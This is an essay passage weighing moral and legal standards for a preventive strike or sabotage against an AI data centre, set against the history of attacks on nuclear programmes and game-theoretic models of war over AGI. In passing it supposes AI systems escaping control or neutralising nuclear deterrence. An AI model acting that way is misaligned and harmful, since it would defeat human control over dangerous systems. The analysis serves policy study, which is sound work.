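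It is harder still to say this of a programmer who thinks she is building something safe. But McMahan's theory may protect her less than one would expect. In his 2005 article *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, he imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car freakishly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other escape, because the driver, though not to blame, chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk to others. AI developers have also chosen a risky activity, and some of them say publicly that it could kill everyone.

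However, the driver's car is already heading for somebody. If the experts are right about the 10%, there is a 90% chance that the data centre threatens nobody, in which case an attack would kill people who were never going to do any harm. The cleaners, guards and neighbours would not be liable even if the system were deadly.

McMahan's objection is to killing people, so it counts much less against damaging property. If the foreign government cut off the power, or warned everyone to leave before destroying the building, it would avoid most of the moral problem. But a warning would also give the company time to copy its work to another site. The government would then have to choose between a less effective attack and a deadlier one. The more distant and uncertain the danger is, the stronger the case for accepting the less effective attack.

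Consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, reply that the number of lives at stake can outweigh all this. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, and an attack would certainly stop it and kill 500. The system would kill 800 million people on average, so the expected number of lives saved by the attack is far greater than the number it would take. Bostrom argued similarly in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a state might need to act preemptively and alone, even if this violated another country's sovereignty, as a last resort against human extinction.

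Few philosophers think that rights hold however many lives are at stake. McMahan accepts that killing innocent people can be the lesser evil. Walzer requires the danger to be close as well as terrible. He excuses Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain faced a Nazi victory and had no other effective weapon, but he condemns the later bombing, when Britain was no longer in such danger.

In the consequentialist calculation, the danger need not be close and hardly needs to be certain. By this calculation, even a one in ten million chance of extinction would justify killing 500 people, which is the problem of tiny probabilities again. The calculation also assumes that the attack works and does not start a war. If the company were in a country with nuclear weapons, the risk of war could easily matter more than the 500 deaths.

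The sensible conclusion is that saving enough lives can outweigh the rights of the people in the building, but that a government needs much better evidence to kill them than to cut off their electricity. A 10% estimate that other experts dispute seems too weak to justify killing them, though it might be enough to justify cutting off the power.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. Its usual form does not specify how much evidence they need or how far they may go.

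*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's obligation under human rights law to protect life includes a duty to take precautions against catastrophic AI. In the example, this duty would fall first on the company's own government, which could stop the training with a court order. A government's duty to regulate companies at home does not permit a foreign government to bomb them.

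The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes the principle more precise in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from a rule called maximin, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is usually a foolish way to live, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, thinks it is reasonable when four conditions hold:

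- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The first condition fits AI well, because expert estimates differ widely and are hard to check. People who regard extinction by AI as science fiction would deny that the fourth is met. Whether the second is met depends on what the cautious option is. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing cares a great deal about the benefits lost under a permanent ban, but much less about those lost if the company waited another year.

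Maximin gives less support to drastic action than it might appear to. If the foreign government bombed the data centre, the worst outcome would be a nuclear war followed by the same AI catastrophe, because the company or a competitor could train another system. That is no better than the worst outcome of doing nothing. A pause by one company has a similar weakness, since somebody else may build the system. Only a worldwide halt that nobody could evade would guarantee an acceptable outcome, and only if it did not lead to permanent tyranny. Gardiner's principle can favour such a halt over unrestricted development, but it cannot show that the halt is achievable.

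The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, also forbids the precautions. If a government bans nuclear power because of the risk of an accident, people may burn more coal and die from the pollution. Similarly, training the AI system could be disastrous, but so could bombing the data centre, and a long halt could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. A principle that forbids every option gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

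Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He first requires anyone who uses it to state what harm they want to prevent, how much evidence of it they need before acting, and what they propose to do. The response must then be proportionate to the danger, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify the response must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent responses.

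Suppose the foreign government adopts the rule that people should stop any activity with a scientifically plausible way of killing a billion people. The rule counts against the training, but it also counts against an airstrike on a country with nuclear weapons, because the airstrike could plausibly lead to nuclear war. The airstrike therefore fails the consistency requirement, while a six-month pause probably passes. An airstrike might also pass if the country had no nuclear weapons and no powerful allies. Efficiency would then require the government to use sanctions or cut off the chip supply instead, if either would be enough.

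This is a good answer to Sunstein, but it depends on how the government defines the harm. If the rule covered only human extinction, an airstrike that risked a survivable nuclear war would no longer be inconsistent with the rule. A government that wanted to attack could choose a definition that allowed it. Steel's answer works best when the government sets the definition before it knows which response it will want, just as a company should set its tripwires before it has a valuable model to protect.

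### What each standard permits

The table shows how the standards apply to the data centre. Nearly all of them allow a pause or a refusal to sell chips. A military strike passes easily only if the Security Council approves it or the government is willing to act on the 10% estimate as though it were reliable.

| Standard | Pause, regulation or export controls | Sabotage or cyberattack | Military strike |
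|---|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* test | Does not apply | Forbids anything forcible; the danger is not instant | Forbids |
| UN Charter, if a state acts alone | Does not forbid | Forbids serious physical damage; lawyers dispute the rest | Forbids |
| UN Charter, if the Security Council agrees | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 2002 US doctrine | Permits | Permits | Could permit, with no clear standard of evidence |
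| Last window of opportunity | Does not apply | Forbids anything forcible; nobody intends an attack | Forbids |
| Walzer | Does not apply | Forbids acts of war; milder acts are unclear | Forbids, because there is no hostile intent |
| Luban | Does not apply | Counts against it if rivals would do the same | Forbids |
| McMahan | Permits | Easier to justify if it harms only property | Forbids, unless it is clearly the lesser evil |
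| Counting expected deaths | Permits if the delay costs fewer lives than it saves | Permits if the risk of escalation is low | Permits unless the risk of war is too high |
| Gardiner | Favours a halt that binds everyone | Gives little support; others can still build the system | Gives little support, for the same reason |
| Precaution as Sunstein criticises it | Forbids, if delay could cost lives | Forbids | Forbids, and also forbids doing nothing |
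| Steel | Permits if it creates no comparable danger | Permits if there is no plausible route to a major war | Forbids against a nuclear power; otherwise only if nothing cheaper works |

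## What preventive action against nuclear weapons achieved

Bombing a data centre could be the lesser evil only if it prevented something worse. No government is publicly known to have attacked an AI project for that reason, so the closest evidence comes from attempts to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Over the past eighty years, governments have bombed reactors, sabotaged equipment, killed scientists, threatened allies and paid former enemies to disarm.

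Most of these efforts concentrated on the material for the bomb. However good its designs are, a country cannot build a nuclear weapon without either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which usually comes from thousands of centrifuges.

### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a research reactor from France. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried diplomacy, a media campaign, sabotage and assassination, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann.

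Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor achieved very little. American politicians later praised it for ensuring that Iraq had no bomb in the Gulf War of 1991. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and the reactor was a poor source of it, although estimates of its output varied widely.

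| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

These times assume that Iraq could have hidden what it was doing. Reiter doubts it, because making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site every day. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents that also suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger.

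After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and had him work on a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor had been destroyed while its scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere.

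*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

Tamsett puts more weight on the slower route, arguing that Iraq failed to build a bomb by 1991 because losing the reactor made it switch from plutonium to uranium. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several weapon design problems that affect both kinds of bomb.

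Reiter's argument seems stronger, but the result also depended a lot on luck. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme. If he had waited five years, few people would now call the raid a success.

### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it. He later wrote that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback".

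Israel bombed the reactor that September. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel made that easier by not admitting responsibility until 2018. Few leaders condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors, and nobody has found signs that it rebuilt the reactor. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and Islamic State later captured the region around the site.

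The strike on Syria is the strongest case for preventive strikes. It was also unusually easy, because Syria had put the main part of its programme in one building and depended on foreigners to build it.

### Iraq, 2003

After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much larger than Western intelligence agencies had thought. That mistake made analysts more willing to believe, a decade later, that Saddam was hiding another programme. He encouraged the suspicion by remaining vague about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

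On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

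In an article about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer writes that containment of Iraq had "crumbled" by 2003. International support for sanctions had weakened, but containment had worked in the most important respect, because Iraq had no nuclear programme left. The invasion therefore shows how much harm a false alarm can do. It also shows that a secret programme can lead to war years after it has ended, because nobody believes the government that hid it.

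### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that bombs usually need. This was enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, if Iran enriched it further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Iran could have begun quickly.

On 13 June Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme, but the Pentagon estimated a setback of one to two years, and an early American intelligence assessment had suggested only a few months. In *The Israel–Iran War*, Israel's BESA Center thought it unlikely that Iran could restart the programme. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute had expected Iran to rebuild after any strike,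 perhaps at small hidden sites, which might force its enemies to attack again.

They attacked again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work have never properly begun, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day before June 2025, but they have not returned to any of the bombed ones since. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it says is the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to that text, Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, signed an agreement on new inspection procedures that September and cancelled it in November. The Times of Israel reports in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from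 peaceful activity* (2026) that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

The IAEA does not know where the 60% uranium is or what condition it is in, and it cannot account for about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

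None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for June 2025 and that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. But in destroying much of the programme's machinery, the attackers lost good information about it, and they fought a second war within nine months of the first.

In a 2011 Belfer Center brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with very little nuclear technology may find it too expensive to start again. A state that is still learning to produce the material for a bomb may give up or become more determined. A state that has already mastered the process can rebuild fairly quickly and has a new reason to want a weapon. Syria fits the first description, Iraq roughly fits the second,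 and Iran fits the third, although nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb.

### Sabotage

During the Second World War the Allies tried to cut off Germany's supply of heavy water, which its scientists wanted for a reactor. The only source was a plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Later sabotage and bombing interrupted production, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The Allies learned only towards the end of the war that Germany had been far from building a bomb.

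The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

Estimates differ on how long sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program. American officials told *The New York Times* in 2012 that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's production of enriched uranium had kept growing and that the Stuxnet worm may have helped Iran by revealing weaknesses in the plant. The officials had better information but also had a reason to exaggerate. The delay was probably between a few months and two years.

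One advantage of Stuxnet over bombing was that inspectors could keep working. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. If the sabotage helped make time for the agreement, most of that benefit was lost when the agreement collapsed.

At least four countries have killed, captured or threatened scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, according to a Georgia Tech dataset. The university's researchers warn that targeting scientists may provoke a backlash.

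### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

*The Soviet Union, 1945–54.* Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union before that advantage disappeared. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he said publicly that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

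The United States decided against a preventive war on the Soviet Union partly for moral reasons and partly because the war might have gone badly. A 1949 military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender or keeping the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

Restraint left the world with a Soviet arsenal that grew to about 40,000 warheads, and with crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so restraint turned out far better than a preventive war would have. But this doesn't show that the risk was small, even though survivors can easily conclude that it was.

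*China, 1963–64.* President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be unusually aggressive. His officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. They also asked whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside, but Moscow was not interested. The Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

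Kennedy's main fear did not come true. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and in the 1970s it became a partner of the United States against the Soviet Union. The greatest harm from restraint was indirect. China later helped Pakistan build a bomb, and a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

*North Korea, 1994.* After inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear sites, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American Secretary of Defense, later said his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the nuclear programme. American commanders expected about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework, which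 froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors.

The freeze lasted about eight years. It broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It is now thought to have around 50 warheads, as well as missiles that can probably reach the United States. Of the three cases, this is the one where restraint most clearly failed to prevent what people feared. A war in 1994 could still have been worse, since it would have caused hundreds of thousands of casualties immediately, while North Korea's nuclear weapons have not killed anyone so far.

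### What the two statistical studies found

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps have systematically studied these decisions and their results. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they recorded every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested which conditions made states more likely to do so.

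Three factors did: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly authoritarian target, and conflicting foreign policies. The estimated effect of violent conflict was 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, another team reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

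In a 2009 draft of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own history of the cases suggests otherwise. He thinks the losses expected from a war helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials had worried about condemnation. With so few cases, a statistical test can easily miss such an effect.

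The second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attacks came long before the target could build a weapon, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law.

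This result rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes in the whole period, both by Israel, each against a programme concentrated in one place. States choose their targets, and they presumably prefer those they expect to destroy. Suppose a strike would work 80% of the time against two of ten nuclear programmes and 20% of the time against the other eight. If states attack only the two easy targets, the recorded success rate will be about 80%, but the average for all ten is 32%.

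Selection bias can also make strikes look less effective than they are. If states mainly attack rivals who are determined to get a bomb, those rivals are likely to try again whatever happens. Sixteen attacks are too few to show which bias is stronger. The record also leaves out any governments that never started a programme because they expected somebody to bomb it.

The bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities has partly tested what Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012. They thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel did not attack the facilities until 13 years later, after the two countries had exchanged missile strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to achieve little because Iran had scattered its facilities and might have secret ones. The missing uranium and the plant at Isfahan suggest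 they were right to warn of this, even though the bombs hit most of the known targets.

### Treaties, pressure and payment

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by agreement failed. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. Stalin was already building a bomb and did not trust a body that America's allies would dominate, so he might have rejected the plan even if the United States had agreed to give them up first.

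The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and required all other members to accept inspections. In 1963 Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though many of its members never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. Inspectors also failed to detect Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. The IAEA later gained stronger inspection powers in the countries that agreed to them.

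American protection gave Washington a great deal of influence over its allies. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the plan when the United States threatened their security relationship. Taiwan yielded to similar pressure that decade but secretly continued some of its work. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. These successes took little effort, but both governments depended on American protection, and the same kind of pressure could hardly stop China.

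Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Some people think the invasion of Iraq frightened Muammar Gaddafi into disarming, though he had offered to discuss his weapons well before it. Libya was also a long way from a working bomb. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels to overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm. Disarmament worked in Libya, but Gaddafi's overthrow and death made it much harder to persuade other governments to disarm.

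From 1991, the United States spent billions of dollars through the Nunn–Lugar programme to help the countries of the former Soviet Union secure nuclear material, destroy missiles and find civilian work for weapons scientists. The programme deactivated more than 7,000 warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the weapons on their territory. It is probably the most successful effort in this history, but it had the consent of governments that badly needed money. The aftermath was discouraging, because Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

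The record of peaceful methods also has a selection problem, because the states that gave in were mostly weak, dependent or not very committed. Still, these methods ended several programmes without driving them into secrecy, and when they failed they rarely killed anyone.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear programmes and AI development both depend on scarce inputs and have long lead times. Advanced chips are to AI roughly what plutonium and enriched uranium are to a bomb, and MIRI's team points out that very few companies can make them. Chip factories and large data centres take years to build, which gives other governments a chance to notice and negotiate.

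| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the nuclear experience apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Fairly well, while few companies make them |
| Lead time | Years to build reactors or enrichment plants | Years to build factories and data centres, but only weeks or months for a training run | Partly |
| Civilian use | Confined mostly to energy, medicine and research | Spread across the whole economy | Poorly |
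| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | A finished model can be copied in hours | Hardly at all |
| Threshold | A known quantity of material; a test explosion | No agreed level of capability | Hardly at all |

Civilian use already makes nuclear technology harder to control. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and India used a research reactor from Canada to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. But inspectors can recognize the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and most of the economy does not depend on reactors. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is much harder to control because its civilian and military versions often function identically. They say inspectors would have to look so deeply into a country's economic and military secrets that governments would refuse. Their paper appears in *The Artificial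 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but it would do less to prevent loss of control, because a commercial system could escape as easily as a military one.

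A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Bombing an enrichment plant stops it from producing the uranium that each new bomb needs. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's missing stockpile of enriched uranium, which remained dangerous after the plants that made it were gone. But the stockpile is a fixed amount, which Iran can use only once.

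The lack of a clear threshold makes mistakes more likely. Before the war, the IAEA could measure how much uranium Iran had and how close it was to weapons grade. Governments have no comparable way to measure how close a rival is to superintelligence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. The invasion of Iraq is a good example, and it happened even though inspectors knew what to look for and were in the country at the time.

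Kreps, who studied strikes on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, concludes that the period of uncertainty before AGI may be more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster but more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, in effect argues that speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The nuclear cases support transparency more than speed. Inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003 and had detailed knowledge of Iran's programme until June 2025, and they would have had less time to investigate faster programmes.

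## Would attacking an AI project buy time or start a war?

Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria did not lead to wars, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a leading AI project would probably mean the United States attacking China or the reverse. The attacker would take a much bigger risk and would need a long and useful delay to justify it.

### Why a state might fight over power its rival does not have yet

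Wars are puzzling because they destroy things both sides want. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome at once and avoid the destruction. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. One reason is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to use power it will gain later.

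Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 1 a year for the next 11 years. If they fought now, the first state would win half of it but lose 0.2 in the fighting. Next year its rival will make a breakthrough in AI, and after that the first state could win only 5% of it by fighting.

- If it fights now, it gets half of 11, minus 0.2, which is 5.3.
- If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole stake, worth 1. For the other ten years, the rival need only match what the first state could get by fighting, which is 5% of 10, minus 0.2, or 0.3. The total is 1.3.

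The first state therefore attacks, even though both would be better off sharing the stake equally for 11 years, which would give them 5.5 each. The rival would promise this today, but after the breakthrough it would gain 4.7 by breaking its word. Robert Powell made the same point in 2006. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), he showed that a shift in power can lead to war even if both states have complete information. Better intelligence would not be enough to prevent this kind of war.

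The prospect of enough damage would prevent war. If war did more than 4.5 in damage to the first state, that state would get less than 1 by fighting, so it would do better to accept its rival's offer. Nuclear retaliation would easily do that much damage.

In reality the first state could not be sure that the breakthrough was coming. Suppose the balance of power stays the same if it doesn't come. The table shows how probable the first state must consider the breakthrough for war to become the better choice.

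| Cost of war | Chance of a breakthrough that would justify war |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Above 11% |
| 3 | Above 25% |
| 4 | Above 50% |
| 4.4 | Above 83% |
| 4.5 or more | None |

A state needs very little evidence to justify a war if it expects small losses, which is alarming if leaders underestimate those losses. As the expected losses approach 4.5, the state has to be nearly certain. However, a government that expected the breakthrough to destroy its country would value the stake far more highly, and Patell and Guest think it might accept even a risk of nuclear war.

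### How often fear of the future leads to war

Dan Reiter, the critic of the Osirak raid, found in 1995 that preemptive wars almost never happen. He counted only three since 1816 in which one side attacked mainly because it expected an attack at any moment: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. This suggests that the fear of striking second rarely starts wars. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because an attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, meant to stop a future threat rather than an imminent attack.

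Preventive motives are more common. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that great powers tend to start major wars when they are still strong but expect to decline. One of his main examples is the First World War, because German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be too powerful to defeat. Reiter lists the same war as preemptive. A government that has feared its rival's growth for years may be quicker to believe that the rival is about to attack.

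Estimating how often such fears lead to war also requires counting the declining states that stayed at peace. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that when a state can see what its rival is building, the threat of preventive war may persuade the rival not to build a weapon. When it cannot, the rival may be tempted to build in secret, and the state may attack a rival that was not building the weapon, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. AI development looks more like the second situation, since better algorithms leave few outward signs.

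### How strong the pressure would be with AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to a preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

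The second finding is surprising because most of the debate is about a country that attacks because it is falling behind. One plausible explanation is that a country with AGI would already know how valuable it is and might also expect it to help win a war, while a country without AGI would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, building AGI first would not end the danger of war, because the country that built it would then have a reason to attack any rival about to catch up.

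The logic of the commitment problem suggests that five factors affect the pressure to attack. For AGI, there are arguments in both directions on each.

| What matters | Why AGI might lead to an attack | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the power shift | AGI might defeat nuclear deterrence | Countermeasures might protect nuclear weapons |
| Speed of the shift | An intelligence explosion could leave little time to respond | Gradual progress would let rivals catch up |
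| Certainty | A visible intelligence explosion would be strong evidence | Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction |
| Chance of success | AI depends on large, fragile sites | The victim can rebuild |
| Cost of war | A state may accept huge costs to survive | Both leading countries have nuclear weapons |

The size of the shift probably matters most. A rival that became much richer but still feared nuclear retaliation could not simply impose its will. Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons before their owner noticed and intervened, partly because states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. If governments agree with him, they have much less reason to attack.

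Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because American aircraft had photographed the missiles and the Soviet Union could end the crisis by removing them. Nobody could photograph an intelligence explosion, and a country would find it hard to prove it had stopped one.

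War could also start indirectly. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would add to the tension over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already damaged its defences. Sabotage of an AI project could therefore make a later war more likely even if nobody noticed it at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are much more confident that states would attack. Patell and Guest place them at the high end of the range of opinion, with Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Some of the gap arises because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are predicting sabotage, mostly without physical strikes, while Burdette and Demelash are estimating the chance of war. Both views would fit a world in which the United States and China constantly hacked each other's AI projects without fighting.

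They would still disagree about what would happen if the hacking failed. The theory behind MAIM requires states to be willing to go further than hacking, but a low chance of war suggests that they usually would not. If rivals expected this, the threat of sabotage would deter them much less.

### Why beliefs matter as much as technology

A state decides whether to attack before it can know what AGI would do, so it has to rely on what its leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI.

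Skipping the usual procedures is worrying because they give people a chance to question the evidence. Those most convinced that the situation is urgent would also be the least likely to discover that they are wrong.

RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks directly. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND uses the game to examine when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses. That caution is appropriate, because players do not suffer the consequences of the attacks they order. Games like this are more useful for learning which arguments lead people to attack than for estimating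 how likely an attack is.

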